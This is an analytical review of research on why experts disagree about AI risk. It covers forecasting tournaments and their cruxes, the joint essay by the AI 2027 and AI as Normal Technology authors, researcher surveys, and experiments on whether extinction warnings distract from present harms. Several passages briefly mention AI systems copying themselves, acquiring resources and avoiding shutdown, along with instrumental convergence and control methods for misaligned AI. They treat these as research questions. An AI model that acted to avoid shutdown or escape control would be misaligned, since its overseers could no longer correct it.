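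A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. Still, the participants had spent 80 hours on the subject and could mostly state the other side's case, so they were not disagreeing out of ignorance. Very few public arguments about AI policy involve that much study and mutual understanding.

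### How to score a crux

Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should converge as events proved one of them right. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and chose the most promising for forecasting. For each of these, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. Nearly all the cruxes would be settled by 2030.

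A good crux is a question whose answer two opponents expect to bring them closer together. The strongest crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". The table gives two participants' forecasts, under the aliases the study used.

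| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To work out the gap they should expect in 2030, we need a single probability that the testers find these abilities. The study took the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Blake's 15% is odds of 0.176 to 1 and Yael's 31.5% is odds of 0.460 to 1. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 0.285 to 1, or about 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

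0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = about 21.7 points

So the answer should bring them about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues scored cruxes on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities. On that scale, the answer should close 5.35% of the gap, or about 1.2 points. No other question was the best crux for nearly as many pairs.

Blake's forecast would hardly change whatever the testers find. The two are expected to converge because years will probably pass without the dangerous abilities appearing, which would make Yael less worried. If the testers do find those abilities, Yael would become more worried and the gap between the two forecasts would grow in percentage points.

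The low score is partly a matter of arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect a better than 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. People who are nearly certain always expect to learn little, but they can still learn a lot if they turn out to be wrong. The median sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance that the testers would find these abilities, but would go from 0.1% to 1% if that happened. The figure of 5% therefore measures how much the participants expected to converge, and a surprising few years could bring them much closer together.

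Some of the other candidates did worse than expected:

- **Economic growth.** Whether the US economy grew by more than 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group. Participants were also split over what truly explosive growth, of more than 15% in a year by 2070, would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four saw no effect.
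- **Mandatory testing.** Whether the US government required developers to test AI systems before deployment would not change either median forecast. This sounds like bad news for the legislator's testing bill, but most participants were asking what such a law would tell them about the world in 2030. A law might reduce the risk and also be a sign that AI had become more alarming.
- **Other people changing their minds.** Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their views. The concerned participants would be much less worried if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. The median sceptic would not react at all, so this question would, on average, push the groups further apart.

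Conditional forecasts of this kind may not be reliable. After concerned participants spent about ten minutes considering what would follow if AI caused two deadly and escalating disasters by 2030, their median forecast was that the chance of catastrophe would rise to 37%. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than where they had started. Concerned participants also often said that new policies would barely affect their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because of new interest in policy.

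### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI reducing people's average rating of their own lives to below four out of ten. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of these harms over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the median sceptic at 30%. The groups disagreed mostly about when such harms would happen.

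| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the columns do not add up to 100%.)

Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that societies might decide not to deploy powerful systems widely.

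For a government, the most useful row in the table is probably the one for this century. The final medians differ by a factor of more than 160 on existential catastrophe by 2100, but by less than five on the wider set of harms over the same period. The median sceptic even gave a higher probability than the median concerned participant to one outcome, misery caused by people misusing AI (4% against 2%). The size of the dispute therefore depends heavily on which harms the question covers. It depends less on whether a few people would survive, since the groups also disagreed about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which the concerned group put at 32% and the sceptics at 1%.

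Several sceptics also thought that even their own low estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

### Worldviews

The last explanation was that the two groups' different views of how the world works led them to different conclusions about AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. Given how many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents, the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent.

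A participant with the alias Teshi described the sceptics' reasoning as "default-success" and the concerned group's as "default-failure". If five independent things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has an even chance, the probability of extinction is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3%. If five independent things must all go right for humanity to survive, again with even chances, the probability of extinction is about 97%. Both calculations are correct, and the result depends on which outcome someone treats as needing a chain of events. More facts about AI could help people choose between the two views, but neither group thought the other had given it a good enough reason to switch.

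The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. Sceptics doubted that people can learn much about the future from such arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. This resembles a deep disagreement in which people lack a shared way to settle a matter of fact.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suspected the concerned group of special pleading unless it also trusted long arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past needs a theory, because the historical record will always support the other side. The first reader accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. If an argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, the reader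 added, it is probably not strong enough.

"Worldview" is also the least well tested of the four explanations. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from patterns in what participants wrote, and did not measure anyone's worldview separately from their opinion of AI. They argue that if only facts about AI divided the groups, learning a new fact should have changed people's minds. But they admit that participants got little new evidence from the reading and discussion. Eight weeks without convergence is therefore good evidence that argument alone is not enough to bring the two sides together, but weaker evidence that they would still disagree after seeing new facts.

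### Can a track record decide whom to trust?

If the groups trust different people, they can check whose forecasts come true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of the 172 questions in the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

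This weakens the claim that the concerned side should defer to superforecasters about AI, but it does not show that the concerned side is right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, including those on energy and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individually neither did better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with how worried people were about long-term risk.

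People do change their minds about AI in response to events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in April and May 2026 both groups on a newer panel expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected the previous summer. A greater impact need not be catastrophic, but the superforecasters were clearly willing to change their views.

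### Whom the study left out

The adversarial collaboration is the best available evidence that a disagreement about AI can be factual and still persist after a long, well-organised argument. Both sides estimated the probability of the same precisely defined event without having to say how bad it would be, so the gap between their estimates, 0.12% and 20%, is factual by the stipulation test.

But this debate was between forecasters and people worried about AI catastrophe. No group represented AI ethics, and the organisers did not ask anyone to choose between preventing catastrophe and reducing discrimination. Timnit Gebru might agree with the sceptics' 0.12% but reject almost everything else about the exercise, including the decision to spend eight weeks on the probability of extinction. A sceptical superforecaster might also be a convinced longtermist. The study shows how hard it can be to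 resolve one part of the wider dispute, but it did not address how to rank the harms.

A fuller study would apply the stipulation test to that ranking by asking people from AI ethics and AI safety to divide a fixed budget twice, first assuming their own forecasts are correct and then assuming their opponents' are.

### The joint essay of November 2025

Two teams of writers who had published opposing views of AI's future in April 2025 later looked for predictions they could all agree on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

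That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop where they spent two days trying to find strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they failed. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. It appeared as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of it turns on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. The five agreed on 11 points:

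1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually.
2. Strong AGI, if companies built and deployed it soon, would not be normal at all.
3. AI will probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
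6. Nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values.
7. Today's AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems on their own.
8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. Rapid, secret improvement of AI by AI would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

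Points 6 to 11 would give the legislator some help with a testing bill. People who expect superintelligence within about a decade and people who doubt it will come in any foreseeable future both want frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to evaluate the models. Both groups would probably back the bill, which resembles transparency and audit laws that some states have already passed. The list does not help her with hiring software, because it doesn't cover discrimination, surveillance or labour. Many people in AI ethics would also object to point 10.

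The second point is the most interesting for the study of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed if strong AGI came within a decade. Both teams therefore agree on what its arrival would mean and disagree only about whether it will happen. This is close to an ideal crux, and the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration never found one as good. The teams may have to wait until the 2030s to learn who is right.

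### What stayed in dispute

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and that progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think no company can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. They expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

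The teams also read the same test results differently. All five people accept that a high score on a programming benchmark does not make a system a good software engineer, but the *AI 2027* team think the gap between scores and real ability is smaller, and treat some benchmarks as important evidence that AI is close to automating research. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith in control methods that would work even on misaligned AI. The others think these methods would fail against systems much more capable than people, so safety would depend entirely on alignment.

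Narayanan and Kapoor had argued earlier that a middle position between the two views is hard to build, and the disputes over causes help to explain why. A compromise date for strong AGI, such as 2050, would need its own account of what sets the pace of progress, and averaging the two forecasts does not supply one. If AI can improve itself inside a data centre, 2050 is probably much too late, but if it has to learn from the world, there may be no sudden arrival to put a date on.

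The two teams can still agree about the near term because their accounts predict similar things for the next few years. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament had likewise often agreed about short-run developments but differed about extinction. So a correct joint forecast for 2027 would do little to show which team is right about 2040.

### The forecasts a year later

In one of their shared forecasts, the five writers expected that in early 2029 the world would probably still look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to "independently discover new science".

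People could disagree about what would count as a miss because of the word "independently". An AI system might, for example, prove a new theorem after people had chosen the problem for it. Narayanan and Kapoor could also say that their bottleneck, slow feedback from the real world, matters least in mathematics, because checking a proof doesn't require an experiment. That would be a fair defence of their wider theory, but the forecast would still be wrong, because it made no exception for mathematics. The *AI 2027* team signed the same sentence, so a miss would count against both teams.

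The *AI 2027* team have revised their dates in both directions. At publication, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. By November 2025 these had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable indicators at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The AI Futures Project, which publishes their work, subtitled an April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

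Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, in a passage that Asterisk quotes, that their "whole thesis might be wrong". They say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

That makes AI's contribution to AI research the most important number for both teams, but it is also among the hardest to measure. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic of *AI 2027* pointed out that the scenario's own team put the speed-up of AI research at only 17% of what they had predicted for that date. A defender replied that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the figure is more of an educated guess than the others. The two teams were already working together on measures that could show early which future was coming when they published the joint essay.

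## Surveys and survey experiments on values and attention

The structured debates brought together a few dozen people, and none of them represented AI ethics. Surveys reach far more people and can cover moral views as well as forecasts. They can help show whether people who rank AI's harms differently also differ in their values or only in their beliefs.

### Values, beliefs or both?

Nobody appears to have published the obvious study, a survey that puts the same moral questions to researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety. It might ask how they weigh a wrong done to one job applicant against a tiny chance of death for millions, or how much people not yet born should count. The available surveys cover only one of the groups, or ask both about something else.

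Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues came closest in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them, recruiting mainly through a conference that attracts both communities. But they asked about methods, such as how useful interviews and experiments with people are for studying AI's harms. Researchers with a technical background valued such work less than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". This fits the suspicion that the two sides trust different kinds of evidence. However, Bo and colleagues grouped researchers as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative, and a technical researcher could belong to either community.

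*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured beliefs more directly. The 111 respondents, mostly academics in machine learning, rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement, in short | AI safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
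| People overstate the catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always switch off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The safety researchers differed most from the others over whether people overstate the risks and whether an off switch would work. These are mainly factual disagreements. Respondents agreed more about what researchers ought to do. Of all respondents, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people overstate those risks. At least 20% must therefore have held both views.

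The statement about AI welfare is the closest to a purely moral question. Field describes support for it as similar across the groups, but the safety researchers' average was a full point higher. This difference may mean little because the survey included so few safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of the sample, about ten people, and probably only seven answered this part, since their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh. Most came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

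Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Of the respondents, 63% knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents one of four short texts at random, three warning of danger and one ordinary news story, their opinions barely changed.

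### What AI researchers worry about most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London ran a much larger survey, which 4,260 AI researchers answered. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses their answers. The team's first report on the survey was titled *Visions, values, voices* (2025), but many of the questions about values concern policy rather than moral principles. Two-thirds of the researchers, for instance, thought that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

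The researchers answered one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call this result a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term dangers.

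The answers don't favour AI ethics much either. Among the researchers, 4.5% named bias, 4.0% privacy and 3.8% inequality. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, which the team counted separately from existential risk. It seems that most of these researchers would put neither camp's best-known concern first.

Asking researchers only for their greatest worry also leaves out what they worry about slightly less. The same survey let them tick as many harms as they liked from a list, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77% ticked misinformation, nearly nine times the share who named it as their greatest worry. So the 3.4% doesn't measure how many researchers take existential risk seriously. Field notes that in a large survey by AI Impacts, a project that studies expert opinion on AI, roughly 40% of researchers saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. A researcher could see that much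 risk and still name another worry as the greatest, as the great majority did in the first survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction, because this treats them as having a privileged view of the future and gives them no chance to raise other concerns. AI Impacts' choice of researchers is also a problem. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that it had not recruited from the two leading conferences on AI ethics. The London team had a related problem, because it drew its list from people who had published on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing, and so will have reached people in AI ethics only if they had also published in those fields.

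Even so, the London survey gives some evidence that beliefs affect priorities. Among the roughly half of respondents who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to worry most about hype (10% against 2%). Some differences are harder to interpret. For example, 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. Women may give fairness more weight, or they may know more about bias because they have experienced it, in which case the gap would partly reflect different beliefs.

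### Clues about values

The best direct evidence on the moral attitudes of people in AI safety still comes from 2024, when about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers filled in questionnaires that included standard psychological scales. Both groups scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism. The effective altruists scored higher than the alignment researchers on compassion and lower on liberty.

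Only about a quarter of the effective altruists surveyed agreed that longtermist causes should be their movement's main focus, though they expected more than 40% to agree. They also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk, but wrongly predicted that the movement would rank AI risk near the top. Effective altruists therefore overestimate support for longtermism within their own movement, as do critics who treat them as uniformly longtermist.

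The respondents volunteered after seeing posts on two internet forums, so they may not be typical. Since nobody gave the same questionnaire to AI ethics researchers, the results can't show a difference between the camps. Ethics researchers might also score high on compassion and low on traditionalism. The two camps could still disagree about who most needs compassion, which a general scale wouldn't measure.

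Another way to look for differences in values is to study how people argue. *Why They Disagree* examined Lex Fridman's podcast, using several language models to count the points on which optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. It separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved. On existential risk, 40% of the roots concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. On jobs, 48% concerned forecasts, 38% causes and 7% values.

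Values mattered more in arguments about AI and human relationships, where they accounted for a third of all the contradictions. One guest, Eugenia Kuyda, argued that AI companions can measurably reduce loneliness. Another, Andrew Huberman, doubted that comfort from a machine was the same good as comfort from a person, though he did not dispute her measurements. The two never debated each other, and there were few such arguments. The figures for values are also less certain than the rest, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated and the models had to infer them.

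Even experts' ratings of risk contain value judgements. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks, including discrimination, unemployment and dangerous AI capabilities. The experts worked through three rounds and saw one another's reasons. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies did nothing new.

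However, the study counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Equating the first two thresholds implies that a life is worth $100,000, about a hundredth of the value American regulators use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. The low financial threshold may help explain why so many different risks could qualify, and it means that a catastrophe in this study can be far less severe than extinction.

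The experts' personal worries didn't always match their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when they chose the three risks that concerned them most. They may have cared about something the severity scale didn't measure, which would suggest that their values influenced their choices. But they rated severity only for risks they knew well and chose their top concerns from the whole list, so the two rankings also came from different mixes of people.

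### Do warnings of extinction lower concern about present harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim into causal steps. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which draws effort away from present harms. Defending it requires showing that hype and investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that present harms got less attention as a result. The second step is doubtful, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment boom and the fear.

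Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a simpler version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments, each with different participants, between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

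Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

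The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

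An asterisk marks an effect that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so at the usual 5% threshold they could have expected three or four false positives if the headlines had no effect.

If the headlines had distracted people, the six numbers in the last three rows would be negative, but only one is. In Study 1 the existential headlines even made participants think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps by making AI seem more powerful in general. Across the groups in Study 3, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated the impact of the two as roughly equal if they happened.

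In Study 2, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. A biased hiring decision might have seemed minor to them beside the end of humanity, even though it was no less likely. Study 3 found no such effect. Its margin of error, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. But Study 3 had no British participants, and it asked people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. A small drop remains possible.

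Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, responded to the study by admitting that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the political version of the fear, that safety campaigners would crowd out ethics campaigners, had not come true either. In his view, the two coalitions had often benefited from each other even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

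The experiments measured opinions immediately after people had read five headlines, so they can't show what years of news coverage might do. Participants also didn't have to prioritize, since they could give every harm a nine, whereas the legislator with time for one bill has to leave something out. An experiment closer to her situation would ask people to divide 100 points, or a fixed budget, between the harms.

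### Which warnings move people to act

If talk of extinction absorbed the public's attention, people should at least find it gripping. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, campaigners who want the public to demand AI regulation, tested this in October 2025. Their study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), looked at which messages would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and they believe that AI poses an existential risk.

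The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages, and so saw each message three or four times. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked in the bottom two for most groups. The campaigners suggest psychological explanations, including that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine a danger with no precedent, but they did not test these against one another.

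But the results don't show public support for AI ethics concerns in general, because respondents also tended to reject messages about inequality, and none of the six themes was discrimination or surveillance. People may respond to harms that could happen to them or their children, whether or not experts class those harms as present. Those who don't expect biased software to turn them down may find that problem as remote as extinction.

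The method also measures only relative appeal, so the least compelling of the 18 messages could still persuade many people. Choosing a message on a screen is much easier than writing to a politician. The test was not independent either. The campaigners who ran it had already argued that extinction was a poor theme for the public, and they wrote the extinction messages.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They noticed that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. On this evidence, attention to a present harm may help those who fear catastrophe. People who put present harms first might welcome the extra support but might also worry that their allies will lose interest in grieving families once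 a frontier testing law has passed.

### Grants, staff and legislators' time

Many critics who make the distraction claim are more concerned about institutions than about newspaper readers. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini said that putting hypothetical existential harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Public opinion could stay the same while a foundation changed its grants or a minister reassigned staff. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

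An AI governance researcher, who admitted to being closer to the safety side, looked for signs of this in late 2023, after a spring of heavy news coverage of extinction. Several measures pointed the other way:

- **Grants.** In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, raising the yearly rate from about $114,000 to $443,000. For Timnit Gebru's institute, the yearly rate rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. That November ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms.
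- **Online searches.** Interest in most of the AI ethics advocates and organisations on the researcher's list was as high after the coverage as before, or higher. A statistical model linked searches about existential risk to slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.
- **Social media.** Prominent AI ethics advocates gained followers at least as quickly during and after the coverage, and in some cases faster.

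The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is evidence for the claim that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with harms to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle those harms. That may have been a sensible division of labour, but only if those bodies did handle them.

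None of these measures can settle the matter, because they don't show what would have happened otherwise. ChatGPT made every subject connected with AI more prominent in 2023, and grants for AI ethics might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The researcher who modelled online searches tried to allow for general interest in AI, but assumed that no other hidden factor affected both kinds of search, and accepted that this was unrealistic. Grants also take months to arrange, so any effect on funders might not have appeared by August.

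### How to test the institutional claim

A better test needs a comparison. Suppose two similar states each spend $2 million a year on enforcing the law against algorithmic discrimination. One opens an office for frontier AI safety, and the other doesn't. Two years later the first spends $2.2 million on discrimination and the second $2.8 million. Spending has risen in both, so a simple before-and-after check would find no distraction. But if the first state would otherwise have followed the second, the new office cost anti-discrimination work $600,000 a year. (The figures are invented.)

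The comparison would be fair only if the two states had been following similar trends beforehand. A state that opens a safety office might also have a governor who cares little about discrimination. Researchers would therefore want several years of earlier budgets from more than two states.

Foundations could provide similar evidence if they released their records of rejected applications as well as their grants. If ethics proposals of the same quality were rejected more often after a funder took up catastrophic risk, that would support the distraction claim. If the new money came from the funder's climate or education programmes, those fields might have lost out, but AI ethics would not have.

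Legislators' time is harder to measure, though committee calendars and staff diaries would help. Researchers could also run an experiment with legislative staff. All participants would read the same briefing on hiring discrimination, a random half would also read one on extinction, and each would then schedule ten hearings on any subjects they liked. Comparing the two groups' schedules would show how many hearings on hiring discrimination were lost, and whether the hearings on extinction replaced those or hearings on something unrelated, such as roads.

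Whether warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms depends on what the legislator with one bill to write would have done without them. If she had already decided to write a bill about AI, writing the testing bill prevents the auditing bill. But if the warnings are what interested her in AI, she might otherwise have written a bill about housing, and the rejected applicant would have been no better off. The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries found that the public ranks AI well below war, climate change and unemployment, so any AI issue has plenty of attention to draw on from outside AI.

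### Do the same people worry about both?

Polls regularly find that many people worry about each kind of harm. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs. These figures do not show how many people have both worries. Even if both came from one poll, the overlap could be anything from 17% to 57%. If the two worries were unrelated, it would be about 34% (0.60 × 0.57). A lower figure would suggest that one worry tends to displace the other, and a higher one that they go together.

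The little evidence available suggests that concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe go together, though weakly. In a student's survey of 82 people, concern about AI safety and concern about AI bias had a correlation of 0.28. People who answered the safety questions first were no less concerned about bias afterwards, and gave more support to policies against it. With so few respondents, this is only weak evidence. In the London survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name privacy as a worry (5% against 2%), and also more likely to name existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi found that people's ratings of existential and immediate harms formed two distinct clusters, so the two worries are not just one general fear of AI, though they can still rise and fall together.

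Broad support for reducing extinction risk is weak evidence of how people rank it against AI's present harms. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares polls on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The question didn't mention any present harms, so someone could agree and still want the government to deal with discrimination first.

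The 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues came closer to making experts choose, because each could name only three top concerns out of 24 risks. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% would have named each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). These five include concerns associated with both camps, and fewer than a third of the experts named each one. Experts could have picked concerns from both camps, but the totals for each risk don't show how many did.

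## Publication records and fieldwork on the two research communities

A researcher can worry about both discrimination and extinction without ever working with anyone from the other field. Publications are a better record of contact between the two fields, because they show who has written papers together and whether authors answer the other field's arguments or ignore them.

### Who writes with whom

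Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 computer science conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". A language model then removed papers mainly about other subjects, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

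Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same group. Two people are linked if they have written a paper together. Suppose a network has ten links, of which five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers and two cross between the fields. Homophily is then 80%. Each field's own figure is lower because its total includes both crossing links. Five of the seven links involving a safety researcher stay within safety (71%), and three of the five involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics (60%).

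In the real network, homophily was 83.1%. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

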